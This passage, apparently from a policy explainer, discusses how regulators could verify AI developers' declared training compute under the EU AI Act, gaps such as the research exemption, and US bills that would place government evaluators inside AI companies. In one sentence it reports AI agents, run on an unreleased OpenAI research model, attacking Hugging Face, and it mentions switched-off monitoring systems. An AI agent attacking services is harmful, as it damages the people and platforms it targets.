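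The energy figure could be a useful check on the computing figure, but a developer that doesn't know its energy use may estimate it from the computing. Suppose it declares 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and assumes that its data center does 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per joule. The estimate would be

3 × 10<sup>25</sup> / (3 × 10<sup>11</sup>) = 10<sup>14</sup> joules

or about 28 million kilowatt-hours. If the developer had really used twice as many operations, the energy estimate would be too low by the same factor, and the two figures would still agree. A reading from an electricity meter would expose the difference.

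The Commission could probably ask for meter readings or job schedules under Article 91, since it needs them to check whether the declared total is correct. The total matters because computing is one of the criteria for deciding that a model poses systemic risk. But there are several obstacles:

- The six-month rule doesn't cover these records, so the developer may already have deleted them.
- Article 91 requests go to the model's developer, and the records may belong to a cloud company.
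- The Act doesn't cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service. A model that never leaves the laboratory may therefore escape entirely.

The last obstacle probably applies to the internal research model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release it. It also prevents the Commission from using the Act to search data centers for undeclared training runs. The Commission's powers are better suited to checking a released model's documentation, and they would be more effective if developers had to keep monthly totals of GPU hours and metered electricity for each large run.

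### The US proposals

Members of the US Congress have made three major proposals on the most advanced AI, none of which is law yet, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

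The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Under the EU's rules, an official has to know roughly what to ask for, and the company then selects the records that answer the request. An evaluator working inside the company could notice a switched-off monitoring system or an undocumented training run without asking about either. But a government with staff in several companies would hold secrets from all of them, so the draft would need limits at least as strict as those in Article 78. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so they could not begin before mid-2028.
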